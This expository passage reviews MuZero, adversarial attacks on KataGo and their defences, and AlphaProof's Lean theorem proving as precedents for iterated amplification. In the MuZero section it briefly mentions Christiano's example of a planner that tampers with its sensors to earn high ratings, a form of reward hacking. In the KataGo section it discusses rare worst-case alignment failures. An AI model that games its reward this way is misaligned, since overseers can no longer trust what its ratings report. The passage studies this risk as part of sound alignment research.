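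Ought, a research organisation, studied the same problem with human participants. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Owain Evans (2020) reported a test in which people judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. Participants detected some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought described the method as brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

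This experiment tested dividing up the evaluation of an answer, which may be easier than dividing up the work of finding one. It involved only people, with no model learning from their decisions. It still bears directly on the 2018 experiment's assumption that the decomposer's steps are always right, because the participants couldn't agree on which steps were right. Ought expected more varied evidence, larger trees of questions and better instructions to improve the results. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, later commented that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and that he could find no more recent ones.

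## MuZero and planning without a given simulator

AlphaZero's search depends on trying a move, seeing the resulting position, and then going back to try another. It can do this because it has the rules of the game, which it uses to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise when a game has ended and who has won. Few tasks outside board games have rules this exact, and a robot, for example, can't drop a glass to find out whether it will break and then undo the drop.

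MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to search for good moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tested it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which *Nature* published the following year.

### Searching inside predictions

MuZero's neural network has three parts. The *representation function* h converts recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and outputs action probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. If k counts the imagined steps from the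 present, then

s₀ = h(observations), (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

The search works much like AlphaZero's, but with hidden states instead of positions. Each simulation calls g and f once, at the first untried action it reaches, and backs up the predicted rewards and value. Suppose a simulation in a video game covers three actions with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and the network predicts a value of 50 for the resulting state. MuZero discounts Atari rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so the simulation backs up 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5 points.

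After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero uses the visit counts to choose an action and takes it in the real game. The game returns a real observation and reward, and the next search starts from there.

For training, the network receives the observations up to some point in a recorded game, followed by the next five actions the program took. It doesn't receive the later observations. Training minimises

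Σₖ [Lᵣ(uₖ, rₖ) + Lᵥ(zₖ, vₖ) + Lₚ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖².

The three L terms measure the errors in the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities, and the last term penalises large parameters, as in AlphaGo Zero. uₖ is the reward the game actually gave, and πₖ gives each action's share of the search's visits at that step. In board games, the value target zₖ is the final result. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, it is the discounted sum of the next ten actual rewards and the search's estimate of what follows. If the 10 points in the example never arrive, training lowers the predicted reward.

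This loss does not require a hidden state to contain a picture of the board or screen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result a *value-equivalent* model, one trained to predict only what matters for planning. In the game with the pile of stones, for example, a hidden state could record just the remainder when the number of stones is divided by three, which would be enough to predict the winner under good play and to find the winning move.

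MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for positions deeper in the search tree. It also searches past the end of a game, because its model treats finished games like any others and is trained to keep predicting the same result there. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a second network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards. In one search tree for Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, White completed a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. These values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

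### Results with two players and with one

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position in the tree. In Atari, scores are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and human testers are 100. The strongest earlier programs, R2D2 and LASER, learned without a model:

| Program | Median score | Mean score | Screen frames per game |
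|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER | 431% | – | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero Reanalyze gets more from each recording by repeating old searches with the latest network and training on the new results.

Atari games have one player, so these results support Christiano's view that expert iteration doesn't need self-play. MuZero's search needed only small changes to handle rewards during play and scores of any size. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues place MuZero in the same family as expert iteration in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). Thomas Anthony, who led the Hex work, was a coauthor.

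Even random games of Go have a winner, but a beginner in a single-player game may get no reward at all. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753. A program that never scores has only zeros to learn from, so its model gives the search no reward to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because R2D2 scored 2,061 in the same game.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared MuZero's training with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without search. The AlphaGo Zero paper has no such comparison. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, with the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The search-based targets therefore contributed a good deal beyond the network design.

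### When more search helps

In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds, its play kept improving and matched that of AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. The learned model therefore still worked in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

Extra search helped much less in Atari. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off, and declined slightly in very long searches. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the network had already learned most of what search could add.

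Hamrick and colleagues tested the first suggestion by letting trained programs search with the real simulator. Across their tasks, this raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the programs' normal performance. Scores in *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled at 625 simulations, but there the simulator also revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. Errors in the learned model therefore seem to explain only part of the difference between Go and Atari.

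They also measured what search contributes at each stage. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They set random play at 0 and full MuZero at 100:

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
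| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

Search helps mostly during training, by providing better moves to imitate and by leading the program into situations that are more useful to learn from. After training, the network can do most tasks nearly as well without search, although search remained important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Searching just two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go. These results are encouraging for distillation, but they may partly reflect how little planning many of these tasks require.

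### Where the learned model fails

A model is trained on actions the program has taken, but the search must also evaluate others it might take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. It compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the task gave.

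The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the program's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences the program was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate values for the stronger policies that the same program learned later. A search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value. The program may therefore have to improve in small steps, collecting real experience near its current policy before the model can guide it further.

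In the stone game, a model can be right for one policy and wrong for another. Piles of one and four have the same remainder, and under good play the player to move wins from both. Under random play, that player wins with probability 1 from a pile of one and 0.625 from a pile of four. A model that records only the remainder has to give both piles the same value, so it can't evaluate random play correctly.

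He and colleagues then removed the network's action probabilities, so that the search started with no preference between actions. With the learned model, this search failed completely in the spacecraft task and *Breakout*. With the probabilities restored, it improved on the network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but much less than a search with the real simulator did. The probabilities therefore save time and also keep MuZero's search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. The test was harder on the model than ordinary MuZero search is, because He and colleagues replaced the value network with long rollouts inside the model.

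Averaging also provides some protection against prediction errors. In Guei and colleagues' experiments on 9×9 Go, predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average over a longer line of play was more accurate than a single prediction. In *Pong*, the errors tended to go in one direction and averaging didn't reduce them, although they stayed small enough for the program to play well. Larger searches kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man* performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

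### How search exploits errors

Search can make a model's errors more harmful because it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which is often one the model has overestimated. Suppose a program compares 90 familiar plans, each really worth 50 points, with 10 unfamiliar plans, each worth 40. The model's errors are random and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points for familiar plans and 20 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest predicted score is about 55 among the familiar plans and 71 among the unfamiliar ones. The program will choose an unfamiliar plan roughly nine times in ten, and get 40 points instead of 50. Considering more unfamiliar plans would make the problem worse.

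*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a systematic problem for planners, especially where the model has no data. The value function can have the same weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its probability, performance collapsed even with the real simulator. They attribute the collapse to large errors in the values of actions the program seldom took.

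MuZero can correct its overestimates because it acts on its plans. If it chooses a plan with a predicted score of 71 and scores 40, that result enters the training data and lowers the prediction. A program that learns only from a fixed set of recordings, as in the variant MuZero Unplugged, can't correct its predictions this way while it trains.

However, real trials can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In Christiano's example of a planner that tampers with its sensors, the model may correctly predict that tampering will produce a high rating, and the real rating will then match the prediction. MuZero doesn't have this problem in games because the score is the objective.

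AlphaZero got both a simulator for its search and true rewards from the rules of the game. MuZero learns its own simulator but still trains on true rewards, and it needs a great many of them. It trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the usual 60 frames per second. As a precedent for iterated amplification, MuZero shows that the loop can work with an imperfect, learned model of what follows from each action, but it doesn't test whether the loop can work without an external objective.

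### Learned models outside games

Later versions extend MuZero to less game-like conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists Stochastic MuZero for tasks with random events and Sampled MuZero for very large or continuous sets of actions. In 2022, DeepMind used a version of MuZero to choose compression settings for online video, which cut the data required by an average of 4 per cent without loss of quality. Video compression suits the method because a program can compress the same clip many times and measure the result exactly.

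Physical robots are harder, because real trials are slow and the result may be difficult to score. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still lists continuous control as a challenge for MuZero's kind of tree search, and warns that model errors can mislead long searches. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) nevertheless cites several recent systems that pair learned models with planning, including VLA-Reasoner, which adds MCTS to a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

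*WorldPlanner* (2025) goes further than MuZero in replacing the environment with predictions. Its search uses a learned video model to predict what the robot's camera will see, and a learned reward model to estimate progress towards the goal. The video model learned from recordings of a robot handling objects, and it can imitate effects such as a block sliding across a surface. In one comparison with programs trained to imitate human demonstrations, the researchers used the video model as the simulator so that every program started from the same states. This made the comparison fairer, but a plan that exploits an error in the video model would also succeed in that test, and only trials on the real robot could expose the error.

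## Weaknesses found in superhuman Go programs

MuZero's search can go wrong because its model of the game is imperfect. Go programs that search with the exact rules don't have this problem, so if the loop produces reliable play anywhere, it should do so in Go. Researchers have tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which its creator David Wu trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero was trained. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with 128 simulations per move. They then trained a program that beats it in most games.

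### An attacker trained against one opponent

The attacker learns through an AlphaZero-style loop, but its opponent is always KataGo instead of a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network, so it couldn't learn from its losses, and trained the attacker only on its own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The attacker's search uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it can plan to exploit mistakes that only KataGo makes.

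The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random play, so it would have lost almost every game against the full program. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Later, the researchers also increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, so KataGo scored no points there under the scoring rules for computer Go. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker then passed and won. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move, but it won only 1.2 per cent of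 the games. The attacker's network predicted the results almost exactly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions.

Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule against passing early, and repeated the training. The second attacker used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation and found a more serious weakness. With 600 simulations per move, it achieved these results against KataGo without the hand-written rule:

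| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about novice level, and one of the researchers, a Go amateur, beat it. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number.

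A better measure here is *exploitability*, the amount by which the best possible opponent can improve on the result of perfect play. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, two perfect players who alternate colours average 0. The attacker's win rate of 97.3 per cent gives it an average of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 simulations is therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

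### The loop of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The attacker begins with a small group that looks lost by ordinary standards. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game that Wang and colleagues describe.

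KataGo has many chances to save the loop, often by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the loop is captured.

Wu suggested that KataGo counts some liberties more than once. Information spreads across the board from point to point as it passes through the network's layers. In a loop of stones it can return to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again, so that it evaluates a loop with five liberties as if it had ten. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing the colour of one or two stones to break a loop. The change had almost no effect on the score or the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The loop itself therefore affects the evaluation,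 though the test doesn't establish that double counting is the reason.

The attacker also won some games against programs it had never played before. It won 6.1 per cent against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat virtually any opponent. Other people have since used the attack on several top programs.

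AlphaZero may be open to similar attacks. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 90 per cent of games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 simulations.

### Why self-play did not correct the mistake

Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions. The result of a game can correct a wrong estimate of a position only if that position comes up and one player takes advantage of the mistake.

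Loops of this kind are very rare in ordinary play. If they decided one game in a million, they would have decided about 57 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games, and losing all of those would barely change its average win rate. But an opponent who can create a loop on purpose can win nearly every game.

Even when a loop appears in self-play, both players rate it as safe because they use the same network. Neither is likely to spend dozens of moves surrounding it, so the loop usually survives, which seems to confirm the rating. Tseng, McLean and colleagues similarly suspect, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration and leaves a program stuck with a faulty way of judging groups.

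Wu had already fixed other gaps by hand. For example, KataGo receives the output of a separate program that works out ladders, the capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. Someone has to know about a weakness before fixing it this way.

### How much more search helps

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make these mistakes. To find out how much search it needs in practice, Wang and colleagues chose ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them.

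However, attackers can adapt to deeper search. An early version of the attacker, trained against KataGo with at most 256 simulations, captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For the final version, trained against up to 131,072 simulations, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat.

The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million simulations per move, and gave it 1 billion simulations for each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Averaging more evaluations doesn't help if the network overrates the loop in most of the positions before the capture.

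### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions containing loops. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search, winning none of 400 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. They considered Go an unusually favourable case, since the programs are far stronger than humans and an attacker can choose only from legal moves. These were the results of their new attacks:

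| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute (share of defender's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
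| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network design | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a new attack, called the gift attack, in which KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to recapture. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay brings a lost group of the attacker's back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves.

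In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest loop attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to 0, and the loop attacker's from 65 per cent to 3. Tseng and colleagues then trained another loop attacker, which won most of its games.

The second defence automated this contest. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game, but the final attacker still won 42 per cent of its games when the defender used 65,536 simulations. The final attacker's loops differed from the earlier ones in ways that matter little to a human defender.

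A separately trained attacker did well against the defended program when it ran 512 simulations but won only 4 per cent of games when it ran 4,096, so the defence provided some protection. The defence also appears to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against the defended version, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

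The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an online post about the first attacks, suspected that it did, and said extra training would be like "squeezing a balloon", only moving the weakness around. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. They estimated that the program reached top-human level with 32,768 simulations.

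The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer program at 512 simulations without having trained against it, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536 simulations. The attacker's share of computation in the table is high because the transformer program had trained only briefly, but retraining the attacker still took less computation than training that program.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. The cause could be self-play, neural networks in general or, as *Beyond the Board* also suggests, something about the game itself.

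Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a faster way to find weaknesses would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't train a new attacker each time it looks for situations that make a program fail.

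### Average skill and the worst case

One reading of these results is that the training loop produces very high average skill but doesn't guarantee good play in the worst case. This is a problem for iterated amplification, because Christiano's argument requires every round to preserve alignment. A model could agree with its overseer on almost every training question and still behave very differently in a rare situation. Consulting more copies of the model may not help if they all make the same mistake, just as KataGo's extra simulations often repeated its misjudgement of the loop of stones.

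On another reading, the attacks are less informative about the loop, because nobody had trained the original KataGo for its worst case. Christiano also treated worst-case performance as a separate problem. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader answered the worry about unsafe distillation by linking to Christiano's post on techniques for optimising worst-case performance. The post covers adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make a model fail), verification (proving that a model behaves acceptably on a range of inputs) and transparency (understanding how a model reaches its outputs).

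The second reading is a fair response to the original attacks, but the failure of later defences weakens it. Two of these defences were forms of adversarial training, and both failed against new attacks. They weren't a full test of Christiano's approach, since neither used verification or transparency. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. To find attacks faster, they suggest, among other things, relaxed adversarial training, citing Christiano. The attacker then only has to describe a situation in which the model would fail, without producing it in full.

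They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against many different strategies or aim more directly for an equilibrium, as researchers have done in the board game Stratego. If self-play is the cause, iterated amplification might avoid this weakness, because it has no opponent. But it would still learn only from the questions that come up in training, so mistakes on other questions could go uncorrected.

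Adversarial training is also easier in Go than it would be for alignment. A successful attack on KataGo ends in a loss under the rules, so the researchers always knew when they had found one. Training a model against alignment failures would first require recognising them, including in answers that people can't judge without the model's help.

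## Theorem proving, where a proof checker replaces the win

The rules of Go determine who won even when no human could have followed the game. A mathematical proof can be checked just as definitively if it is written in a formal language. A *proof assistant* is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in such a language. Its core, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Most of the work described here uses Lean, a proof assistant with a large library of theorems called Mathlib.

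People usually build a Lean proof with *tactics*, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One tactic assumes "P and Q" and leaves the goal "Q and P". A second splits that goal into two, Q and P, and each then follows from the assumption. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or displays the new state, meaning the available assumptions and the remaining goals. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

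Lean therefore supplies both a simulator and an external objective, as the rules of Go do. But a Go player chooses from at most 362 moves, while a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, a program might have to introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which does not appear in the theorem. Programs handle this by using a language model to suggest a few tactics at a time.

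### Finding a first proof without an opponent

Formal mathematics also lacks an opponent, and the rules of logic don't provide easier theorems to try first. A weak prover that attempts only hard theorems may never find a first proof to learn from, much as MuZero scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, argued that the main use of self-play is to provide a curriculum, a series of problems that get harder as the learner improves. They proposed replacing the opponent with a large collection of statements of varied difficulty. The statements don't need proofs, which makes them much easier to write.

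Polu and colleagues started their loop with a language model that had learned Lean tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. In each round, the model tried to prove every statement in the collection, using a search that expanded up to 512 states and sampled eight tactics at each. The model also estimated how long a proof each goal would need, and the search used these estimates to pick where to look next. They then retrained the original model on all the proofs found so far and began another round.

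They first ran the loop on about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. Over eight rounds, the model's success rate on other Mathlib theorems, with one attempt at each, rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent. The average proof it found for the training theorems shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, even though it was proving more of them.

To test whether the learning mattered, Polu and colleagues compared expert iteration with a version that kept searching but never retrained the model. Expert iteration also uses computation to collect data and retrain, so they estimated how the search-only version would have done with that extra computation. Expert iteration still improved considerably faster. They extrapolated the estimate from a fitted curve rather than doing a separate run, but the gap was wide.

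A second experiment controlled the difficulty of the problems. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, with the depth of combination ranging from zero to six. Polu and colleagues supplied 100 proofs, all at depth one. The loop eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth six, while search without retraining proved none. The proofs found at one depth had trained the model for the next, just as answers to easier questions had prepared the model for harder ones in the 2018 amplification experiment.

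The last experiment added 327 exercises that the researchers had translated into Lean by hand, mostly from textbooks for school competitions. The target was miniF2F, a set of competition problems. With 64 attempts at each problem in its test set, the model solved 33.6 per cent before the loop, 35.2 per cent after training on Mathlib theorems alone, and 36.6 per cent after training on the full collection. The model solved only 100 of the 327 exercises during the loop. Polu and colleagues took this to mean that the collection had too few problems at intermediate levels. Their model could rarely connect more than two or three difficult steps.

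### Eighty million problems for AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero approach to Lean on a far larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains that every game of Go starts from the same empty board, from which self-play can reach every other position. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needs a large and varied supply of statements to prove.

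Few problems exist in Lean, so the group trained a version of DeepMind's Gemini language model to translate the many that exist in ordinary language. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then practised on problems that had an expert translation, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's. Translations proved equivalent became further training data. The finished translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, usually with several versions of each problem.

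Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, the translator was right on its first attempt 60 per cent of the time, and only 33 per cent in combinatorics. Mistranslated statements can still be useful for training, because they are precise statements that the system can try to prove or disprove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator left out "greater than 2", the statement would be false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. AlphaProof could disprove the faulty version and learn from the disproof, even though it can't be expected to settle the conjecture itself.

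A scheduling program called the "matchmaker" picks a statement for each attempt and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those it always proves or never solves, and it drops statements that have been disproved. After a failure, the next attempt at the same statement gets more computation. The matchmaker does part of the job of an equally matched opponent in Go by keeping the problems neither too easy nor too hard, but it can only choose from the statements it has.

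Producing the statements took about 100,000 TPU days in total, more than the 80,000 used to train AlphaProof to prove them. In Go, producing the opponent took no computation beyond the games themselves.

### How the search and the training differ from AlphaZero

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. Given a Lean state, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A tree search like AlphaZero's, but with two main changes, uses both outputs.

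One change deals with goals that split. In Go, a player needs one good move, but when a proof splits into two goals, AlphaProof must prove both. It works first on the goal that looks hardest, because if that one fails, the work on the other is wasted. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, and the value of a split state is the value of its longest branch. If two goals need three and five more tactics, the value is −5, not −8. Two goals needing four tactics each would have a better value, −4. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

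Splitting a theorem into parts resembles the way a person divides a task in iterated amplification, but Lean guarantees that proofs of the parts combine into a proof of the whole.

The other change is that AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the entire proof attempt and can return to any part of it, so it never commits to a tactic, whereas a Go program has to play a move and wait for the reply. AlphaProof also samples additional tactics at promising states that the search visits often, in case the network's first suggestions missed the right one.

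AlphaProof's network learns to reproduce the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero's learns to match the search's visit counts. The kernel has confirmed that these tactics work, although there may be a shorter proof. The network also learns to predict how many tactics were left at each point. Failed attempts don't update the network, which keeps errors out of the examples but means the system learns nothing directly from a problem until it has proved or disproved it.

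The network learned to do much of what had previously required search. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more search.

### Training on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on a set of problems built around the target. Gemini generates variants of the target, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. It then generates more from the promising variants, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on the variants and the target together, so that proofs of easier problems can train it for harder ones.

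Polu and colleagues had pointed out that a prover facing a hard statement has no obvious way to generate easier ones leading up to it. A language model now does this, imperfectly, but Lean still checks every proof. These are the success rates on problems that the group kept out of training, with the average computation spent on each problem:

| Method | Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
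|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search time from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, adds about 11 percentage points. Going from 12 hours of search to 500 days of training, a factor of 1,000, adds roughly another 15. Hubert and colleagues don't report how search alone would do with 500 days, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of the variants from the benefit of the extra computation.

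### The 2024 Olympiad

The group froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO and tested it on that year's problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one of the combinatorics problems took them more than a day. The geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. Where needed, Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99 and 98 per cent of the wrong answers for two of the three problems it went on to solve, but only 7 per cent for the third.

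AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. It solved neither combinatorics problem. With the geometry problem, the combined system scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July, more than a year before the paper in *Nature* described the method in full.

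The result is strong evidence that the loop can work without an opponent when a checker can verify proofs exactly. But it also relied on people for the translations and on a general language model for the answers and variants.

### Formal and informal proof in late 2026

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score of 35 points by writing proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI gave the model the same time as human contestants and no access to Lean or any other tool. Three former IMO winners graded the proofs. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one participant contrasted AlphaZero-style search with the newer practice of teaching a language model to write Lean code, where the model can reason as it likes and check its steps as it goes.

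By 2026, systems of this newer kind were working on research problems. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten solutions had complete Lean proofs. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, developing the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

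On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

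The other results depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

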